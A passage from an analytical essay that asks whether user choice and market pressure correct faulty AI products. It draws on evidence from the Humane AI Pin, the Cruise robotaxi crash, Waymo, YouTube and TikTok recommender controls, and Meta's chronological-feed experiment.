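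If the report is accurate, this may be better evidence of market pressure than the redesign was, because users by then had a real choice. However, the report gives no usage figures. It also suggests that fixing a product's security does not necessarily win customers. Some people object to continuous recording itself and others see no use for it, and stronger encryption would not change either group's mind.

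By October 2026 Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault, which takes no automatic screenshots and searches only what the user has added. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* found that many early comments were hostile, though one person said he used Recall all the time and wanted it to work across his devices. Context Vault gives people far more control over what goes in, but it may be less private than Recall in one respect, because it can use AI that runs on remote servers, while Recall does its processing on the PC.

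### The AI Pin and its buyers

Humane's customers had a much more direct effect. The company, founded by former Apple employees, released the AI Pin in April 2024 for $699. People wore the small, screenless device on their clothes and spoke to it. Humane marketed it as an alternative to a smartphone for calls, messages, photographs and questions to an AI assistant.

Reviewers disliked the AI Pin intensely. Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer with a very large audience, called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed". TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup* lists overheating, unreliable AI and no way to connect to the owner's phone. The Verge's reviewer thought the pin's biggest problem was slowness, and once waited 13 seconds for an answer that misidentified the Brooklyn Bridge.

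Humane had hoped to ship about 100,000 pins in the first year, but had shipped only about 10,000 after four months, according to Quartz. Sales data obtained by The Verge show that customers returned more pins than they bought between May and August. Silicon Republic's *The Humane AI Pin is facing a wave of product returns* (2024) reports that about 1,000 purchases were also cancelled.

MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) reports that only about 7,000 pins remained with customers, which would mean customers had returned about 30% of those shipped. It also puts returns at $1 million, which at full price is only about 1,400 pins, or 14%. The two figures may measure different things. Either rate would be alarming for a company with one main product and lifetime sales of about $9 million.

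Humane cut the AI Pin's price to $499 in October, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025, HP agreed to buy parts of the company for $116 million and the product was discontinued, as Nolan reported in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (2025).

The first three steps clearly held. Owners could see that the pin was slow and often wrong, they minded, and they could return it and go back to their phones. The fourth is harder to judge. The response was certainly expensive, but nobody knows what a good enough repair would have cost, or whether Humane could have made one. The fifth failed because Humane withdrew the pin instead of releasing a better one.

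Market pressure removed a bad product, but it did not protect the customers who had kept their pins, and they suffered most from its failure. In its letter to customers, Humane gave them ten days to save their data before it switched off the servers, after which a pin could do little more than show its battery level. It offered refunds only to people still within 90 days of purchase, according to The Decoder (2025). Anyone who had bought a pin in the summer and learned to like it lost both the device and the money.

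### Unpredictability or poor performance

The AI Pin offers some evidence, though not proof, that consumers reject unpredictable AI. The device might or might not recognise a famous bridge, so its owner has to check the answer on a phone, which defeats the purpose of leaving the phone at home.

But several of the complaints were about predictable faults. The pin was reliably slow and did not connect to its owner's phone. Even if it had worked consistently, these faults would have made it a poor purchase at $699. Unlike a chatbot that drafts letters, the pin saved little time even when it was right, because a phone could do most of the same jobs faster.

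The sales figures do not record why people returned their pins, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Poor performance seems the more likely main cause, with unpredictable answers making it worse. Isolating the effect of unpredictability would require comparing two devices of the same speed, price and average accuracy, one that made its errors in a few known situations and one that made them at random.

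The AI Pin is also weak evidence about safety. A wrong answer about a bridge is annoying but rarely dangerous. The pin's clearest physical hazard was its charging case, which was recalled because it could catch fire. That risk didn't depend on AI, and companies have recalled consumer products for similar hazards for decades.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise's driverless cars could kill people, including many who had never chosen to use them. On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet and added to her serious injuries.

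Cruise's early public statements described the first driver's role and the robotaxi's braking but left out the dragging. Its staff played a video of the crash in meetings with officials without pointing out what happened after the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that internet problems had kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that they had meant to deceive officials.

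On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a human driver. The department said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a collision like this one.

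A year later Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. In December 2024 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the business, said it would stop funding the robotaxi work because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It planned to use Cruise's technology in driver-assistance systems for personal cars.

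Very little of this was market pressure from passengers. The injured woman was a pedestrian, not a customer, so she could not take her business elsewhere. She could seek compensation in court, though how far product liability should extend to AI is still debated. Passengers might well have deserted Cruise once they learned what had happened, but the suspension came too soon to tell. If the state had left the decision to them, some would probably have kept riding, because the fault endangered people outside the car rather than those inside.

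Investors did play a part. General Motors' Cruise business needed far more money, had lost its driverless permits in its main market, and faced a stronger rival. Competition for future passengers contributed to the final decision, but only after regulators had stopped the service.

The steps held to varying degrees for Cruise. An investigation revealed the fault, and people minded it. Passengers in San Francisco could have switched to other taxis, but the fault was so expensive for Cruise because of the suspension. At the fifth step, Cruise concealed part of what had happened but also made a real repair. The recall counts as a safer design because it changed what the cars would do in the same situation, and the end of the robotaxi business a year later counts as a withdrawal.

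The crash is also a partial test of Stuart Russell's prediction that one robot cooking a cat would end the domestic robot industry. The accident and the misleading disclosure that followed helped end Cruise, but the robotaxi industry survived because regulators and passengers treated Cruise's rival Waymo separately. This gives the market argument some support, because most of the damage seems to have fallen on the careless firm.

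### Waymo's passengers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, continued to carry passengers in San Francisco after Cruise stopped. Alphabet reported over 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Waymo reported over 400,000 in February 2026, across six American metropolitan areas.

Waymo's passengers use an extremely opaque product. They cannot find out why the car slowed down at one junction and not at the next, and few of them could interpret the software if Waymo showed it to them. They can end the ride early but cannot steer. Waymo provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week, which suggests that many people accept this as long as the car reliably takes them where they want to go. This agrees with experiments by Logg and colleagues, in which people readily followed a black box when they had not seen it fail.

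Waymo's published safety record is good. Its researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the result depends on how well they matched the human estimates to the roads its cars use. The distance was also too short to show much about deaths. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so fewer than one death would be expected over that distance even with average human drivers.

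Passengers could not learn this record from their own rides, since someone who travelled ten miles a day in a Waymo would need about 22,000 years to cover 80 million miles. Passengers can judge whether the car arrives on time and brakes smoothly, but they have to rely on published statistics or regulators for the risk of a fatal crash. A comfortable, punctual robotaxi that was twice as dangerous as a human driver would feel much the same to them as a safer one.

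In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented repeated violations, and federal regulators were already investigating. A passenger might have noticed the bus, but the ride may have been smooth, and the people in danger were the children getting off the bus.

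## YouTube: weak controls over recommendations and an audience that stayed

Waymo's passengers can tell whether the car has taken them to the right address. YouTube viewers can also tell when it has recommended a video they don't want, but they have almost no way to find out whether pressing a button to object had any effect. If they stop using YouTube, they lose access to a huge library of videos, many of which they won't find elsewhere.

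### How a recommender turns clicks into rankings

YouTube's recommender system predicts which videos each person is most likely to engage with next, based on what they have watched, skipped, liked and searched for. It shows those videos on the homepage or beside the video that is playing, then uses the person's response to adjust its next predictions.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, measured how strongly YouTube's recommendations follow what users watch. They created simulated users that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as left-wing politics or criticism of religion. Depending on the topic, its share of homepage recommendations was 2% to 11% before the viewing and 20% to 37% after.

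A simplified example shows how such a system can follow a viewer's behavior and still disappoint her. Suppose it ranks videos by the number of minutes it expects her to watch. She has a 10% chance of clicking on a 20-minute cookery lesson and watching it all, so the lesson scores 2 minutes. She has a 50% chance of doing the same with a five-minute video of car crashes, which scores 2.5 and comes first, even if she would say that she wants to learn to cook. If she presses "dislike" on the crash video, its score might fall to zero, or only to 2.4, which would still put it first.

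She cannot look up which of these happened. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, YouTube did not publish specific information about the signals its recommender uses or how people can adjust them. Watching her recommendations doesn't help much either, because they change from day to day anyway, and she never sees what she would have been shown without pressing the button. To find out what a button does, someone has to compare many people or simulated accounts that sent YouTube different signals.

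### Mozilla's experiment with 22,722 volunteers

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made this comparison between December 2021 and June 2022 and describes the method in its *Quantitative study*. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. Five of the groups got a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube's videos. In four of those, the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth, the button sent nothing.

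The volunteers received about 568 million recommendations during the study. Mozilla paired each video a volunteer rejected with the videos YouTube later recommended to that person. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and classed the later video as a "bad recommendation" if it was too similar to the rejected one. Mozilla used their judgments to train a model that estimated the similarity of the more than 160 million remaining pairs.

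Mozilla's *Does this button work?* compared YouTube's user controls with a button that sent no feedback. It reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. According to Tubefilter (2022), the bad recommendation rate was 39% in the comparison group and 22% in the "don't recommend channel" group, a fall of 17 points and a relative reduction of roughly 43%.

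The 39% rate makes YouTube look worse than it was, because the research assistants judged many pairs that Mozilla had selected as likely to be similar. Mozilla used a model to estimate a rate of about 2.3% across all pairs in the comparison group. If the buttons reduced this rate by the same proportion, "don't recommend channel" would lower it to about 1.3% and "not interested" to about 2%. For someone who had rejected one video, these are the shares of recommendations that would resemble it. People who had rejected many videos would see unwanted ones more often, since each new recommendation could resemble any of them.

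Some of these videos were only tiresome. After one volunteer removed a video about a grandmother eating cookie dough for lunch from their watch history, YouTube kept recommending similar videos for three months, dozens of them about people who had eaten or drunk something they shouldn't have. Mozilla's earlier research had collected more serious cases, including a children's video about a cartoon train that led, through autoplay, to a graphic compilation of train wrecks. Even a perfect "not interested" button would not have helped there, because a small child watching alone is unlikely to open a menu and select it.

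### What the volunteers tried instead

Mozilla also asked volunteers about their attempts to control what YouTube recommended, and received 2,757 responses. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports that 39.3% of those who had used YouTube's controls thought their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% thought they had changed, and 23.0% described mixed results. People in the last group often complained that unwanted videos disappeared for a while and then came back.

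These people had installed a tool with "regrets" in its name, so they were probably more annoyed than the average viewer, and Mozilla did not claim that they represented YouTube's audience. Their accounts are more useful for showing what frustrated users do. Some logged out or opened a second account before watching something they did not want to affect their recommendations. Others avoided videos they would have enjoyed because they feared YouTube would recommend too many similar ones.

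Some viewers avoid videos that interest them because they don't trust the recommender to respond in moderation. If it learns from what people watch, it will treat those videos much like ones that bore them. If many people do this, the company's data will understate viewers' interest in a subject and won't show why they avoided it.

Mozilla also found that YouTube could have made it easier to complain. YouTube's own buttons required at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's required one. Volunteers with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and those without it gave about 37. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few people used the buttons far more than everyone else, but it was significant when Mozilla excluded the heaviest users (50 against 23). Volunteers with the button did not watch fewer videos, so lost viewing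 is not an obvious reason for YouTube to keep its controls harder to reach, although the result might differ among viewers who did not volunteer for such a study.

### YouTube's objection

YouTube said its controls were not meant to do what Mozilla expected. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Android Central that viewers could block a video or a channel, but "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers (Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*). The company also said, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that Mozilla's report did not take into account how YouTube's systems work.

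One of the bad recommendations in Mozilla's report came after a volunteer rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau. YouTube later recommended another clip with the same presenter, about transgender people. The volunteer may have been tired of the presenter or of Canadian politics, and YouTube cannot tell which from a single click. Mozilla acknowledged that one rejection might not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that people's later viewing might have given YouTube good reason to recommend similar videos.

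But the objection does not explain every failure. After people pressed "don't recommend channel", videos from the same channel as a rejected video still made up about 0.1% of later recommendations, compared with about 0.4% in the comparison group. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had gone back to the channel themselves, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

YouTube's recommender also generalises from individual videos to topics when selecting what to promote. After simulated users in a study by Liu and colleagues watched left-wing political videos, 28% of their homepage recommendations were on that topic, nearly all from channels they had never watched. A viewer who has seen YouTube infer an interest in a topic from a few videos can reasonably expect it to infer a dislike in the same way.

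### A test in which the "not interested" button worked

Liu and colleagues tested the buttons themselves in August 2022 and got a very different result for "not interested". After each simulated user had watched its 40 videos, it repeated one action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers also surveyed American adults who used YouTube, and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's audience. The table compares their findings with Mozilla's.

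| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the user disliked | 94% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |

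Much of the disagreement probably comes from how persistently users rejected videos. Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each on average, on many subjects, and kept using YouTube as they pleased. Each simulated user had up to 40 chances to reject videos on one topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. The two studies also measured different things. The simulated one was small, with five users for each combination of topic and action, and it counted only the first ten recommendations.

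Both results could therefore be true. A determined viewer can clear a topic from the homepage, while someone who presses the button occasionally will see little change and may conclude that it doesn't work. For the recommendations beside a playing video, Mozilla found the controls slightly less effective, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any of them.

The survey answers suggest that many viewers were using the wrong button to object to recommendations. Almost everyone knew about "dislike", one of the weaker controls in both studies, but only about half knew about "not interested" and about a third knew about "don't recommend channel". Of those who knew about "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. YouTube could have helped many viewers by making its better buttons easier to find, without changing how it ranks videos.

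### Why continued use does not prove satisfaction

Mozilla's volunteers were frustrated enough to join a study of YouTube's faults, but few of them left the platform. In the 2,757 survey responses, Mozilla counted five mentions of giving up YouTube and 224 of avoiding or ignoring particular videos. The survey would have missed most people who had already quit, because they had no reason to install the extension.

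Viewers' reluctance to leave is consistent with the size of YouTube's audience. YouTube reported in 2017 that people watched a billion hours of video on it every day, and in 2019 it still claimed more than a billion. These totals don't show that viewers approve of the recommendations, because viewers cannot accept or reject the recommender separately from the video library. A student who finds the best explanation of calculus on YouTube has to put up with whatever appears beside it. Network effects add to the problem, since people who make videos go where the viewers are, and viewers go where the videos are. A rival with a better recommender would still have far fewer videos to recommend.

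The totals also include time people spend scrolling past videos they don't want, so someone who has to search for a good video spends longer in the app than someone who finds it immediately. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that popular recommenders optimise clicks, time spent and similar metrics because these are easy to measure and improve, although they are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They later added that the evidence for concrete harm from recommenders was quite weak and speculative. Some people also keep watching because they find it hard to stop, a problem that researchers have studied more closely on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok than on YouTube.

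A more favorable explanation is that the fault is too small to leave over. If about two recommendations in a hundred resemble something a viewer has rejected, and each takes a second to ignore, most people will sensibly stay. This may well describe most of YouTube's audience. But total viewing time does not distinguish these viewers from those who are upset by what they see and have no good alternative, so a company that tracks only that total has little reason to treat the two groups differently.

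Vendrov and Nixon nevertheless expected the market to solve the problem eventually. They argued that companies had not built recommenders that served users' real goals because the research was difficult and would benefit rivals as much as the firm that paid for it. They thought technology companies would invest heavily once someone showed that such a system was practical and profitable. Their argument depends on users rewarding the better system, but they also observed that hardly anyone uses detailed preference settings, because managing them takes too much effort. A recommender that asked people about their goals would have to take much less effort than those settings do.

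### Controls that do nothing

A company could also respond to complaints by offering a control that has no effect. The small adjustments that won people over in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues were real, but *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) also tested a fake control. People were given a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly changed how popular the posts were. The slider worked for some participants and merely shuffled the feed for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked.

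Participants also tended to blame themselves when the feed did not do what they expected, even when the slider was behaving randomly. This self-blame protects a firm from complaints. A viewer who thinks she caused a bad recommendation by clicking on the wrong video will try to be more careful, as some of Mozilla's volunteers described, and won't blame the product.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, found a much weaker effect on satisfaction. In the study, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake one or none. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. Only people who used the slider became more satisfied, which fits the idea that they expected it to improve the feed and judged the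 feed accordingly. It fits this better than another of the explanations the researchers had considered, that people simply like having a control available.

Research outside social media gives another reason to doubt that false control is very persuasive. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

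A firm therefore probably couldn't keep many unhappy users by giving them a button that does nothing. Neither Mozilla's study nor the simulated one suggests that YouTube tried this, since all four of its controls had some effect. The more realistic danger is that a firm offers a weak control and points to it when critics complain, while users cannot measure for themselves how little it does.

### When users can choose their recommender

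MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, gives some idea of what people do when they can easily change recommenders. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) let MovieLens users switch between several algorithms while keeping the same site and films. A quarter of users tried the feature, and most of them switched only a few times, trying some of the options before settling on one.

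Users most often chose an algorithm that predicts each person's ratings from patterns in everyone's ratings, closely followed by one that looks for films similar to those the person already likes. Far fewer chose a list based on average ratings, which was the same for everyone. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but Ekstrand and colleagues could not directly predict from these differences which algorithm a person would prefer. A company that tries to infer its users' preferences from the properties of its lists might have the same difficulty, and could learn more by letting them choose.

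The other three-quarters may have been content, unaware of the feature, or not interested enough to try it. A quarter would still be a large share for a commercial service to lose. If YouTube let outside firms supply recommenders for its library, viewers could reject a bad one without giving up the videos, and firms would have to compete on the quality of their recommendations. But we can't infer from MovieLens how many YouTube viewers would switch, because MovieLens users came to the site for film recommendations and had more reason than most to care how it produced them.

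### The 2026 test of TikTok's controls

The most recent independent test of such controls was on TikTok, whose main feed depends even more than YouTube's homepage on signals people send unintentionally. TikTok lets users refresh the feed, filter out keywords and mark a video "Not Interested". But users find "Not Interested" in the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding the video, and neither is obvious.

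In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how users' actions change their TikTok feeds. They recorded everything an account sent to TikTok about the videos it had watched, and replayed this from new accounts to give them identical histories. They then had each copy behave differently and compared the feeds. In one experiment, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and under 5% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". That last share was about the same as for accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

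The button therefore had a strong effect, at least for a user who pressed it every time. The researchers then ran 15 trials covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced the unwanted topic significantly more than skipping did.

They also tested what happened when an account stopped objecting and started watching the topic again. For accounts that had skipped the videos, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 trials, meaning they saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. It returned in only five of the 15 for accounts that had used "Not Interested".

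This is arguably what a good recommender should do for cooking videos, because people's tastes change, but it could be harmful for sports betting. A man who is trying to stop gambling might mark 50 betting videos "Not Interested" and then watch a few on a bad evening. If the recommender gives more weight to his viewing (a revealed preference) than to his earlier clicks (a stated one), it will undo what he asked for. The button doesn't let him specify that his request should stand even if he later watches betting videos.

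Kaplan and colleagues did not test the keyword filter or the refresh option, and the activity on their accounts was more narrowly focused than any real person's. They also warned that TikTok may change how its controls work, which is a problem for the whole field. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and stayed valid only briefly, and noted that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts. A company could improve a control after bad publicity and weaken it a year later, and users would be unlikely to notice.

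There is little sign that departing users pushed companies to offer these controls. Liu and colleagues say that calls from academics and journalists contributed to YouTube's changes, so the changes were a response to voice, mostly from people who study the service professionally. Regulation may now strengthen that kind of pressure. Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* reported in 2022 that the European Union's new Digital Services Act would require platforms to explain how their recommendation algorithms work and open them to outside researchers. With that access, researchers could repeat their tests whenever a company changed its software, without recruiting thousands of volunteers or reverse-engineering an app each time.

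## Facebook, Instagram and TikTok: why people keep using feeds they would rather limit

In the early years of Facebook's News Feed, many users, unlike YouTube viewers who press "not interested", did not know that software was choosing what they saw. They believed they saw every post their friends made, so they had no reason to complain about the selection.

### People who did not know that Facebook filtered their feed

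Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each person whether a story that a friend shared with all her friends would appear in the person's own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left any posts out. When they missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

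Seven people assumed that friends whose posts never appeared in their feeds did not post on Facebook. One woman had never seen a post from a particular friend and concluded that the two of them weren't close.

The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted that week or over a few days, with the hidden posts marked. Nineteen participants were initially dissatisfied or angry, but 21 came to appreciate the filter as they read on, because much of what it hid didn't interest them, such as birthday messages between other people. When participants reviewed ten posts that Facebook had shown them and ten it had hidden, they wanted to change its decision on only 17% of them. They were much less happy with how often it showed each friend's posts, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category, for example from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown".

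Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Twenty-one had begun trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or being more careful about what they "liked". Three used Facebook less. One of these, the woman who had misjudged her friendship, had stopped using it because she felt Facebook had lied to her.

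Learning about the filter therefore led far more people to work around it than to leave. If a tenth of all users had cut back, as three of these 30 did, it would certainly have affected Facebook's business. But few users will spend up to three hours with a researcher examining what their feed leaves out.

The people who already knew about the filter all posted as well as read, and they opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the others. If this pattern holds generally, the users most able to notice a fault in a feed also have the most to lose by leaving. The study was small, though, and more people have probably heard of feed algorithms since.

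### Newest posts first

The obvious way to make a feed more predictable is to show the newest posts first. Users then know why a post is at the top and can check that the feed follows the rule, though they still can't foresee what their friends will post.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. From September 24 to December 23, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a chronological feed and left the others with the usual algorithm. The experiment used data from over 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to CJR. Iyer explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) that participants had responded to invitations at the top of their feeds and agreed to share data about their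 activity.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the algorithm. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. For every 100 minutes the average user spent, that is 173 minutes with the algorithm and 137 with the chronological feed, so the chronological feed reduced use by about 21%.

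Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports that over the three-month study, participants with the chronological feed spent an extra 2.19 hours on TikTok (up 36%) and 5.63 hours on YouTube (up 20%). That is about a minute and a half more a day on TikTok and just under four minutes more on YouTube.

Chronological order also changed what appeared in participants' feeds. The Annenberg School reports the share of each kind of post and how much that share changed.

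| Kind of post | Share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes after three months.

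### The emergency changes of 2020

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later disputed the finding about untrustworthy sources in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed algorithm during the experiment. Meta designed these "break-glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported them, so readers could mistake an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for the normal one.

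Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around this time. As a rough illustration, suppose the normal algorithm showed 100 untrustworthy posts and the emergency version showed 76. If the chronological feed showed 68.8% more than the emergency version, it would have shown about 128, so the increase over the normal algorithm would be 28% rather than 68.8%.

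This rests on three assumptions, none quite right: that the changes caused the whole fall, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues, and warned that a surge of false claims about the election might have hidden part of the algorithm's effect. Their criticism weakens the case that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. It does not show that the difference in time spent was a mistake, though nobody knows how the emergency changes affected that difference.

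Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the collaboration as its independent rapporteur, also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the project's independence, according to Iyer, but he considered the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The outside academics had the final say over what they published.

### Predictability against interest

The results for the chronological feed count against the argument that users abandon systems they cannot predict. Participants given this feed, which follows a simple, visible rule, used it less. Some of their time went to YouTube and TikTok, whose recommenders are no easier to understand. If the result carried over to everyone, a company that alone switched to a chronological feed would lose about a fifth of the time people spent with it, some of it to rivals with opaque feeds.

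The experiment doesn't isolate predictability, because the two feeds contained different posts. Someone whose cousin posts 20 times a day sees all 20 posts in a chronological feed, even if only one is worth reading. People may well have wanted a predictable feed but wanted an interesting one more. Either way, a company has much the same reason to offer the less predictable feed.

Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concluded that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, because users liked the content less, saw more untrustworthy material and spent less time on the platform. That is a fair objection to this design, but the fall in use does not show that participants were worse off. The company would record the same half-hour loss for someone who gave up posts she enjoyed as for someone who had been trying to cut that time.

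The experiment also could not show what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed, because participants' friends still had the algorithm, which affected what those friends saw and shared. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, notes that an algorithm can change what people post by rewarding some kinds of post with a larger audience. In that study, people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm had selected than after reading tweets in chronological order. It is unclear whether such reactions last.

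A more recent experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that a chronological feed doesn't necessarily drive people away. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to the platform's own ranking or to chronological order for seven weeks. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which summarises the results, users who switched from chronological order to the algorithm engaged more and their political opinions became more conservative. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

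Part of the explanation is that users with the algorithm began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to chronological order. Turning off an algorithm therefore leaves some of its effects in place, because it has already influenced whom the user follows. The same paper estimated that chronological order would increase engagement in about a third of the months it examined. The large fall on Facebook and Instagram may depend on how many posts were available to those feeds and on what was happening in late 2020.

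### Use that people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much social media use comes from self-control problems. They offered some people temporary payments to use social media less. These people still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time. This option reduced use substantially, even though someone with perfect self-control would have little need for it.

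From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who uses social media two hours a day, that would be about 37 minutes a day, or over 200 hours a year. The researchers got this figure by fitting an economic model to the experiment. They could not directly observe which minutes a person would have skipped with better self-control.

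Use fell by only about 21% in the chronological-feed experiment, so in principle people could have been glad to lose all of that time, but they could equally have missed it. The two studies don't show which, because they covered different people and apps, and nobody asked participants which of the lost minutes they missed.

The estimate is a problem for the fourth step of the market argument, which requires that losing customers cost the firm more than a repair. A navigation company that corrects its map keeps drivers who might have left, but if a social media company cured its users' self-control problems, it would lose nearly a third of the time they spend on its platform, even if every user stayed. The repair would be worthwhile only if the company otherwise stood to lose more than that from users leaving.

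People may fail to make this threat because they underestimate the problem. Allcott and colleagues found that people paid little attention to how today's use would affect tomorrow's habits, and were only partly aware of their lack of self-control. Someone who expects to spend 10 minutes on Instagram and spends 40 has a reason to want a limit, but she will not look for one if she expects to spend only 10 minutes the next day.

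### How engagement can rise while users lose

A company that wants to serve its users well might still fail to, because it sees what they do and has to infer what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to maximise its users' welfare but observes only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, meaning that what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want.

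In a simplified version, a woman watches one-minute videos and would otherwise spend each minute on something worth one point to her. A video worth 1.5 points gains her 0.5 points, and one worth 0.95 points loses her 0.05. After each video, impulse carries her on to the next with probability *p*, so she watches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) videos per visit on average. The table shows four possible feeds.

| Feed | Value of each minute | Chance of continuing | Average minutes per visit | Net gain per visit |
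|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 points | 50% | 2 | +1 point |
| More useful | 2 points | 75% | 4 | +4 points |
| More compulsive | 1.05 points | 90% | 10 | +0.5 points |
| More compulsive still | 0.95 points | 95% | 20 | −1 point |

Compared with the original feed, the more useful one doubles her time and quadruples her gain, while the compulsive one increases her time fivefold and halves her gain. A company that tests both and measures only time spent will pick the compulsive feed and may believe it has found what she likes best. She will keep opening the app because she still gains a little from each visit.

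With the last feed, she loses a point every time. If she realises this, she deletes the app, and her use drops from 20 minutes a visit to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where changes to a platform can steadily raise engagement until users quit "cold turkey", so a company tracking engagement would see only improvement before they left.

People can eventually punish a company for a harmful feed by quitting, but this happens late and does little to help the company work out which earlier change was the mistake. People who are only partly aware of their self-control problems may take longer to quit, or never quit.

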